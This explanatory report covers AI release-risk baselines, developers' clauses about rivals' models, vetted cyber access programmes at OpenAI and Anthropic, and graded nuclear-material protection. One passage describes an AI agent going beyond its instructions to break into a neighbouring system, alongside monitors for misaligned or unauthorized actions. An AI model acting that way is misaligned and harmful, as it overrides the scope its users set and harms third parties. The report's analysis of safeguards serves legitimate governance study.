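If OpenAI had published pass marks for Astra's safeguards in August, it would still have had to decide what to compare the model with. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to a chosen baseline, while absolute risk is the total. A developer that calls a release safe may mean that the total is small, or only that the release adds little to a total that is already large. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. But the result depends on the baseline, and developers use several.

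### The baselines in use

OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which its Frontier Governance Framework repeats, measures a model's uplift against the tools available in 2021, before any company had released a capable chatbot. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report used the tools of 2023 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons still uses a world with only the best AI models of that year. Those models included GPT-4, so a new model gives somewhat less uplift by Anthropic's measure than by OpenAI's.

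OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity gives no baseline date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, which probably means bottlenecks that would exist without frontier AI. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it considers whether the harm was already possible without frontier AI, and it again gives 2021 as the example. But because the threshold says "existing", a literal reader could still argue that a model doesn't reach it if a rival's model has already removed those bottlenecks.

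OpenAI judges whether safeguards are sufficient against a present-day baseline, which includes rivals' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. A model can therefore count as dangerous because it is far more helpful than the tools of 2021, while its safeguards count as sufficient partly because similar help is already available elsewhere. These judgments are compatible because the threshold measures how much AI has changed the danger, while the release decision concerns how much one more product would change it.

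The earlier worked example shows how much the baseline can matter. The invented developer's protected assistant led to 140 expected deaths a year, compared with 26 if novices had no assistant. Now suppose that rivals also have assistants, and that every attacker uses whichever one helps most.

| Baseline | Expected deaths per year before the release | After the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
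| Tools of 2021, no assistant | 26 | 140 | 114 |
| A rival's older, less capable assistant | 80 | 140 | 60 |
| A rival's equally capable assistant with weaker safeguards | 150 | 150 | 0 |

If a developer's limit is 100 added deaths, it could not release the assistant when measuring against the first baseline, but could when using either of the others. The assistant, its safeguards and the red-team results are the same in all three rows.

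### The argument from substitutes

The case for using rivals' models as the baseline runs as follows:

1. Another model, already available, gives attackers the same help.
2. Attackers who can't use the new model will use that one instead.
3. Holding the new model back therefore prevents little harm.
4. Holding it back also has a cost, because defenders, scientists and ordinary customers lose a useful tool.
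5. So the developer should release it.

The conclusion is reasonable if the premises are true, but they are often weaker than they look.

A rival model is a substitute only if it is as capable at the steps where attackers get stuck, and similar scores on general benchmarks don't establish that. Astra, for instance, solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival at Sol's level would not have been a substitute for Astra, even though many customers might have found the rival and Astra about equally useful.

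The rival model also has to be as easy to use. A novice can open a chat website in a minute, but running a large open-weight model takes some technical skill and suitable hardware, or the money to rent it. These obstacles matter less once someone sets the model up and offers it to others.

The hardest part to establish is that the rival's model has weaker safeguards. Companies publish refusal rates on their own sets of prompts, so a reader can't compare one company's 90% with another's. A developer could get better evidence by paying the same red-teamers to spend equal time on its own model and the rival's. Without such a test, the developer is guessing when it claims that attackers could just go elsewhere.

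A second model can add risk even when an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards is already available. Suppose each of two products has a working universal jailbreak on one day in ten, independently. Someone who can switch between them can get help on 19% of days (1 − 0.9²), compared with 10% for one product. An attacker can also use one model to check the other's answers, which removes some of the protection that comes from a jailbroken model making mistakes.

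Developers usually have options between full release and no release. For example, they can reduce the harm to defenders from withholding a model by giving access only to defenders they have vetted.

### Open-weight models as the baseline

Open-weight models are the most durable part of any current baseline because a company can't take back weights it has published. If a company runs its model on its own servers, it can repair the model's safeguards, and the model then stops being an easy substitute. Developers have studied open-weight models with marginal risk in mind.

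Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking, then compared the retrained versions with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capability. The retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might raise biological capability slightly, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

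The comparisons with o3 and with other open models support the release in different ways. If the retrained gpt-oss was below High, OpenAI's framework did not require High safeguards, whatever rivals had released. The comparison with other open models would have mattered much more if gpt-oss had reached High, because OpenAI would then have had to argue that publishing a dangerous model was acceptable since similar ones were already available. The study's "worst case" is only the worst that OpenAI's researchers could produce in 2025.

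Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had proposed a framework for such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under the framework, an analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework is useful because it includes defences, which capability tests leave out. For example, a model that finds software flaws adds less risk if the software's owners can fix them quickly, and benchmark scores don't measure whether they can. The gpt-oss study mainly provides evidence of the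 added capability.

How long a closed model stays ahead of open ones also matters. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate is more than a year old and concerns general ability, so the lag in biology or hacking could differ.

In the worked example, the safeguards prevented 420 expected deaths a year (560 − 140), or 35 a month. If an equally capable open model without working safeguards appears after three months, the closed model's safeguards prevent about 105 deaths before attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If it takes a year, they prevent 420. A short lag therefore weakens the case for very burdensome safeguards on a closed model, but preventing 105 deaths would still justify a lot of inconvenience. The delay also gives vaccine makers, software companies and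 governments time to prepare.

Leading developers partly determine how long the lag lasts. Other companies can train their models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. In its policy changelog, Anthropic describes distillation as a continuing concern. A developer that releases a strong model may help create the rival model that it later cites as a reason to relax its safeguards.

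### Ten small steps

If ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises the risk by 5% over the level after the previous release, each company can truthfully report that its release added little. Together, though, they have raised the risk by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and after 15 releases it has more than doubled. Since large developers now release models every few weeks, a moving baseline could allow an increase of this size within a year or two without any decision looking reckless.

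Marginal reasoning can also go wrong when two companies are about to release equally dangerous models. Each can point to the other's plans and conclude that its own release will make no difference. If both release on this basis, the public faces a danger that neither company admits to causing and that would not exist if neither had released. The error is that each company treats the other's decision as fixed, when that decision may depend on the same argument.

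One reply is to measure every release against a fixed date, as OpenAI does with 2021 and Anthropic does with 2023. The tenth company then has to report an increase of 63%. But as the years pass, a fixed baseline becomes a worse measure of how much risk a particular release adds. If a strong open-weight model is already on thousands of computers, a weaker new model will still look dangerous compared with 2021, even though blocking it may protect nobody.

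Another reply is to set a cumulative risk budget. Regulators, or the companies together, could decide that AI may raise a given risk by at most 20% over the fixed baseline. If each release raised the risk by 5%, three releases would fit within the budget (1.05³ ≈ 1.16) but a fourth would exceed it (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). A budget would make the industry account for the total increase, but someone would have to divide it among developers. If companies could claim shares in order of release, they would have another reason to rush. No existing body has the authority to divide the budget among developers in several countries, and the risk estimates are so uncertain that companies would dispute even small differences.

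A single company can take the more modest step of publishing both its models' absolute risk and the risk they add to what rivals already pose. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little. Thezvi praised its August 2026 Risk Report for covering both. In its February report, Anthropic had also considered the risk if every developer behaved as it did, which addresses the problem of two companies each citing the other's risk to excuse its own. Publishing both figures doesn't settle which one the release decision should rest on, but it lets readers notice when the company relies on the more flattering one.

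### OpenAI's clause on rivals without safeguards

OpenAI's framework anticipates that another developer may release a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that field, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
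- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, repeats these limits. The company includes the clause because a rival's release could raise the baseline risk and leave OpenAI's own safeguards with less to prevent.

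The condition on overall risk restricts OpenAI less than it seems to, because the baseline already includes the rival's model. In the worked example, once a rival's assistant leads to 150 expected deaths a year, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards until its own assistant led to 149 and still claim that it hadn't increased overall risk. The condition matters more if attackers can't easily switch assistants, or if a second weakly safeguarded assistant gives them more chances.

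The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer keeps OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards in the market, but the company that does have the weakest still determines how far OpenAI can loosen its own. If the next rival's assistant led to 400 expected deaths, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards again. OpenAI intends the requirement to prevent a race to the bottom. It would slow one, and it might stop one if every developer had the same clause, because the developer with the weakest safeguards would have no weaker rival to cite.

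Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the three because outsiders can check it without technical knowledge. A company that had to announce it was weakening its protection against biological weapons because of a rival would immediately face questions about the evidence.

However, OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of the three conditions applies when it does so. The group could decide that a safeguard is good enough partly because attackers have alternatives, and OpenAI would not have to tell anyone. OpenAI has published no estimate of Astra's residual risk, so outsiders cannot tell how much the comparison with rivals counted in the decision on Astra.

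OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is stricter on paper, since it has no clause that lets the company relax safeguards because of a rival. But the company lists "market analyses" among its sources for assessing risk, so rivals' models may still influence its judgment. OpenAI's planned revision of the Preparedness Framework could keep, tighten or remove the clause on rivals.

### Anthropic's condition about its lead

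Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic determines that the risk from the whole industry is high and uses this argument as part of its case for going ahead, it must also publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

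Anthropic's rules apply to the decision to go ahead at all, while OpenAI's clause applies only to lowering safeguards. Anthropic's rules also put that decision in front of people who don't run the company day to day. But Anthropic doesn't promise to remain safer than the rival it cites.

Its separate commitments about competitors mostly concern models that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

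| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed to do so |
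| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind, and their protections are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic may still choose to |

Anthropic would probably be in the last situation most often, because its promises to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic assumes the worse case and adds protections when evidence about a model's own abilities is unclear, but its commitment to delay lapses when evidence about competitors is unclear.

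Anthropic's reason for the condition is its fear that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is different from the argument that attackers have substitutes. Anthropic says it could meet ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

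The argument has some merit, since a pause that only gives the lead to a careless company could make the world less safe. But it depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier reducing risk by more than its models add, and any developer can believe this about itself. Accepting the argument also benefits a company commercially. "Significant lead" has no stated length, so a two-month lead might or might not count.

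Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had given up its unilateral promise to slow or stop. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company with a list of decisions that had put it at a disadvantage, including very aggressive biology filters and a delay to Mythos. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage while rivals continue, but they don't replace the promise, because they give outsiders no rule to cite next time.

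Some people dispute that the earlier promise was that firm. Commenters under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed an earlier essay about such commitments. One noted that the essay had mentioned escape clauses. Another thought a promise to delay "if needed" would be odd if it meant delaying only when others did too. Most readers would probably have understood it as a promise to delay if needed, whether or not others did.

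For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other companies do, so the condition about its lead doesn't apply to them.

### Whether anyone has used these clauses

No developer appears to have formally invoked a clause about rivals' models. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, which the company has not made. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which is the opposite of relaxing them to match a rival. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also rated its own weapons risk as low in August, so it has little need to argue that others are worse.

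Informal uses are easier to find. When the US government restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models before publishing it. Both comparisons were relevant, and Anthropic may well have been right that the jailbreak added little. But neither company had to meet the conditions in its own clause to make its comparison.

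## Can safeguards be enough for some users and not for others?

A comparison with rival models treats each release as a single product, but developers often release one model in several versions. In late June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary let Anthropic restore Claude Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders while Claude Fable 5 remained under restriction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, but Anthropic knew who the trusted defenders were and didn't know who Fable 5's public users were.

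A judgment that safeguards are sufficient applies to a deployment, meaning a model together with its safeguards, its users and how they access it. OpenAI makes this argument in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), writing that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access.

### What the developer can see, block and undo

Most safeguards run on the developer's own computers, so they protect only the channels that pass through them.

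| Channel | What the developer can see | What it can block | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Whole conversations and the account's history | Prompts, answers and tasks in progress | Close the account, though the user keeps earlier answers |
| Programming interface (API), through which customers' software uses the model | Requests, but often not the people behind them | Requests, and some tasks in progress | Withdraw the customer's key |
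| Third-party cloud | Less about the user, the setting and the purpose | Whatever the partner's system allows | Cut off access with the partner's help |
| Customer fine-tuning (further training on the customer's data) | The training data, if the developer reviews it | Harmful training data, and later requests that outside classifiers catch | Delete the retrained model |
| Zero-retention account, whose requests the developer agrees not to store | Each request, only while the model handles it | Requests, in real time | Close the account, with no record of past use to investigate |
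| Internal use | Potentially everything | Potentially everything | Stop the work, though outsiders may already have suffered harm |
| Released weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic warned that a model might be unable to meet the ASL-3 red-teaming requirement if the company released its weights or gave untrusted users "unmoderated" fine-tuning, because retraining can easily remove safeguards. Moderated fine-tuning falls in between, since the customer may weaken the model's refusals but the developer can still check the training data and run classifiers outside the model.

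Real-time classifiers still work on zero-retention accounts, but nobody can go back over a month of requests and notice that they add up to an attack. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive cyber models in these accounts, particularly on third-party platforms.

Developers have the most control over internal use, but the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's eleven-month gap on contractor traffic both happened outside the public products.

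### Evidence about the user in place of limits on the model

Trusted access replaces some technical limits on the model with evidence about the people using it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to set criteria for sharing a version with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The company suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans.

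Anthropic did not specify whether the programme as a whole or each user had to be equivalent, and this matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use the public version, 1,000 of them are malicious, and each of those has a 2% chance of getting dangerous help past the safeguards, so about 20 succeed. The company then gives 5,000 approved people a version that answers everything.

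If approved users may cause as many successes in total as the public does, the programme passes with up to 20 malicious members. That is 0.4% of the group, four times the share among the public, so the programme could pass because it is small, even if its vetting were worse than none. If each approved user must be no riskier than a member of the public, the company can accept only one malicious person in 50,000, which means practically nobody in a group of 5,000.

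Monitoring would catch some malicious members, so the real limits on their number would be looser. But the company also has to expect malicious people to apply, because they want the version with fewer restrictions. The test also gets harder to pass as membership grows. Under the first reading, only one member in 2,500 could be malicious at 50,000 members, instead of one in 250, just as the company starts admitting people it knows less well.

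### What each control can establish

Vetting provides evidence of identity and past conduct. A company can confirm that an applicant works on a hospital's security team and has responsibly reported software flaws for years. A convincing false identity defeats this check, and even an accurate check can't establish what the applicant will do next year. When a company approves a whole organisation, it also relies on that organisation to choose its staff well.

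In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI announced that from 1 September all individual accounts in its vetted programme would need hardware security keys, physical devices that users must have to log in. These keys keep out someone who has only a stolen password, but they don't limit what the account's owner can do.

Key monitoring, which tracks the digital credentials that software uses to reach the model, can reveal theft by other signs, such as a new location or a sudden jump in traffic. It works best when the thief behaves differently from the customer, so a thief who makes a few plausible requests a day is harder to spot.

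Logging is the main protection against insiders, meaning people who misuse genuine credentials. Logs record what someone asked for and what the model did, but they rarely show whether the user had permission. A request to test a bank's login page looks the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a criminal, so an investigator may have to ask for the contract with the bank.

All four controls can work perfectly and still miss an agent that goes beyond its instructions. An honest security engineer might ask a model to attack a test server, only for it to break into a neighbouring system without authorization. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". In August it advised running such agents in sandboxes and stating which systems they may touch. It was also "strongly encouraging" customers of Codex, its coding agent,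 to switch to a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. Customers can decline, so OpenAI can't assume that every account has this control.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI announced a vetted access programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. By August the programme was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity suite, and had two tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI reported in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it by early September.

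The tiers as they stood in the autumn, along with those Anthropic introduced in October, were:

| Tier | Who can get it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults applying individually, and organisations | Fewer refusals on older and cheaper models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
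| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, and some individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Internal and government red teams, and security testing firms | Simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few verified organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids and flight software |

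OpenAI tested how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests. OpenAI's argument for Blue can therefore still rely on a technical limit, while its argument for Red depends almost entirely on who the users are and how closely OpenAI monitors them.

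The Next Web wrote that OpenAI's framework governs capability and not "who gets the keys". OpenAI could release GPT-5.6-Cyber in August because it rated the model High, but it held Astra back because that model might be Critical. The criticism is partly right. The framework accepts trust-based access as a safeguard against misuse but sets no standard for how trustworthy users must be, so two developers could follow it and vet their customers very differently.

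On 5 November, OpenAI released a more dangerous cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a limited group of Red customers. The company rated it Critical, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI also required extra identity and account checks and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

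OpenAI's vetting becomes stricter as the model becomes more capable. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak at the end of November, even Red customers needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Those using its API had to connect from approved network addresses, and zero-retention projects needed an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Approval doesn't change how a model behaves until an administrator turns on the reduced safeguards for particular people or projects.

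According to the same page, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. In September OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, then expand access through Blue. Nearly three months later, a Blue customer without Red approval still faced the same safeguards on Astra as the public.

Ordinary Daybreak customers are not allowed to pass their access on to their own customers. According to OpenAI, however, a separate programme lets approved partners build the models into security products and managed services. The partner then decides who benefits from the reduced safeguards, so OpenAI has to rely on the partner's vetting as well as its own.

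### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. It first offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The initial partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google and Apple. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by June.

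That month Anthropic said that releasing such abilities more widely would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. It still released Fable 5 to the public that month by giving up much of the precision, since the fallback to a weaker model applies to both attackers and defenders.

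Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes how vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.1 through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Both are forms of one model with the same dangerous capabilities, so one capability finding covers both. Anthropic must judge separately whether the safeguards are sufficient for the public and for vetted users, because it has partly removed the classifiers for vetted users.

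On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created the three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls the safeguards on the company's general models conservative and acknowledges that they block most cyber work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while Red Team reviews may take weeks.

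Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multistage cyber operations. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under every set of safeguards. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. With no safeguards, its success rate was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

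Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results are good evidence that the Defense tier still restricts attacks. In the Red Team Access tier, the safeguards offered no measurable protection on CyScenarioBench, although Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware. That tier's safety therefore depends on Anthropic approving the right organisations and noticing when one misuses its access, which the benchmark doesn't test.

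Stored data is very important for detecting misuse, so Anthropic requires customers to allow data retention. But organisations that already had approval to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero retention could join the programme on those terms until a replacement was ready in the autumn, which would let companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, Anthropic could not rely on later review of these organisations' activity, so its other controls would have to compensate. Anthropic may have judged these customers trustworthy enough, but if so, it was relying more on vetting for the group it could observe least.

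The programme has since reached a third-party cloud. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was available to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. The cloud's own strict controls may help, but they mainly protect the customer's data. Anthropic would still need enough visibility into usage to notice an approved user attacking somebody else.

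### Defenders who are shut out or slowed down

Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Independent researchers are worst off because neither company lets individuals apply for its red-team tier.

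OpenAI concedes that it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, including for work unrelated to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorized actions interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the limits, saying that the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

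To reduce the cost to defenders, the company has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting with organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and it offered Mythos 5 inside its own security product. Money helps a water utility that can't afford the tools, but not a skilled freelancer who can't apply for them.

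There is reasonable evidence that withholding the models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Partners in Project Glasswing reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm said would previously have taken a larger team months. These are the participants' own figures, and the vulnerability total comes from only 33 reports. Even if that total were several times too high, a defender without access would be missing a valuable tool.

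Finding flaws is only part of defence, however. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) wrote that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently, and that it expects verification and repair to become the bottleneck. A team that already has a thousand unrepaired flaws gains little from finding more. Help with writing and testing repairs is more useful to such a team than unrestricted help with attacks, and a developer can offer it with tighter safeguards.

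Users can also easily lose vetted access. GovCon Wire reports that parts of the US National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 after the June export controls. India's cybersecurity agency got access but ran only small experiments because it did not want to expose sensitive data to a model on third-party servers, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Logging gives the developer evidence about a user, but it also deters some defenders.

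### Who decides, and on what criteria

Axios pointed out in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI replied in April that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted access decisions to rest on clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to become more automated over time.

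The criteria on OpenAI's help page are looser than that. OpenAI considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity field, but gives no weights or minimum standards. The last criterion concerns an applicant's usefulness rather than the danger of approving them, and it probably favours large security firms over little-known individuals. A purchase can't guarantee approval, which is a sensible protection against OpenAI selling it, but outsiders can't check how the company applies the rule.

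Anthropic describes which kinds of applicants qualify for each tier. The US government takes part in the review for Specialized Access, so the review includes a party that isn't selling the model. Its involvement also means that the operator of a foreign power grid has to be reviewed with the participation of another country's government.

Both companies have a good reason to keep some details of their vetting secret, since a complete checklist would show impostors what to fake. That reason doesn't apply to publishing results, but OpenAI's August and September posts on Daybreak give only the number of approved organisations, not how many applicants it rejected, how many accounts it suspended, or what any audit of its vetting found.

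### Has anyone misused vetted access?

The companies' published misuse figures are a poor guide to this question. OpenAI reported a rise in attempts to misuse its models when it launched GPT-6 Cyber, but the report covered malicious groups in general, not approved customers. Readers can't work out a rate of misuse from Anthropic's September account of the operations it had disrupted either, because they would need to know how many people had access and how closely the company was monitoring them.

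Whether safeguards are enough also depends on whose idea of misuse applies. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". An approved government agency that attacks foreign networks may be acting lawfully under its own country's rules, but people who depend on those networks would see the harm differently. Identity checks would not detect that harm, because the agency has not deceived anyone about who it is.

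The companies could get better evidence by commissioning outsiders to apply under false identities, borrow an approved employee's credentials with permission, and make suspicious requests from an approved account. They could then publish how many attempts succeeded and how long staff took to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish how often their models refuse, but for Red Team Access and Daybreak Red, where the models refuse very little, the success rate of these attempts would be more informative than the refusal rate.

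## What does the protection of nuclear material show about matching safeguards to danger?

Governments had to match safeguards to danger decades before AI developers did. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the hardest ingredients of a nuclear weapon to obtain, and natural uranium is far less useful to a thief. Nuclear security therefore follows a graded approach, which gives the strongest protection to the material that would do the most harm if stolen.

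Two international documents describe this approach. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty opened for signature in March 1980, sorts material into three categories and sets minimum protection for each during international transport. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes more detailed recommendations, known as INFCIRC/225, which also cover facilities and were last revised in 2011 (Revision 5). These bind states only where supply agreements between countries require it. In 2005 the treaty's members agreed to extend it to cover sabotage and material in domestic use and storage. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021) records that the change came into force only in May 2016.

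### Sorting material by weight, enrichment and radiation

The categories depend mostly on weight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, reprints the IAEA's table in *Appendix M to Part 110* of its rules. The uranium weights count only the named isotope, not the rest of the metal.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
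| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Under 2 kg but over 500 g | 500 g or less but over 15 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more, unirradiated | 5 kg or more | Under 5 kg but over 1 kg | 1 kg or less but over 15 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20%, unirradiated | None | 10 kg or more | Under 10 kg but over 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched above the natural level but below 10%, unirradiated | None | None | 10 kg or more |
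| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Under 2 kg but over 500 g | 500 g or less but over 15 g |
| Used reactor fuel made from natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, or thorium | None | All | None |

Enrichment is the share of uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It matters because a thief with low-enriched uranium would still need an industrial plant to turn it into weapons material. Twenty kilograms of uranium enriched to 25% contains 5 kg of uranium-235 and belongs in Category I. The same weight enriched to 19% contains 3.8 kg and belongs in Category III. Dropping two categories over a small difference in enrichment is crude, but any inspector with the right instruments can check which side of the enrichment threshold a container is on.

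The form of the material matters because time in a reactor changes it in two ways. Reactors create plutonium inside natural and low-enriched uranium, so this fuel moves up to Category II after use. They also make fuel intensely radioactive and therefore harder to steal. Fuel that started in Category I or II may therefore drop one category while it gives off more than one gray of radiation per hour at a distance of one metre. Five hours at that distance would probably kill an untreated person. The lower category assumes that thieves want to survive, and it stops applying once the fuel's radiation falls below the threshold. Revision 5 lets states choose a different category for used fuel inside their own borders.

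### What each category requires

The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* reproduces the treaty's minimum levels of protection for material stored during international transport. Category III material needs an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a barrier with few entrances. Category I material also needs access limited to people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked, and guards in close contact with a response force.

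The IAEA's recommendations for facilities work like a set of nested boxes, and each category keeps the protections of the one below it.

| | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Limited access area | Protected area inside the limited access area | Inner area inside the protected area |
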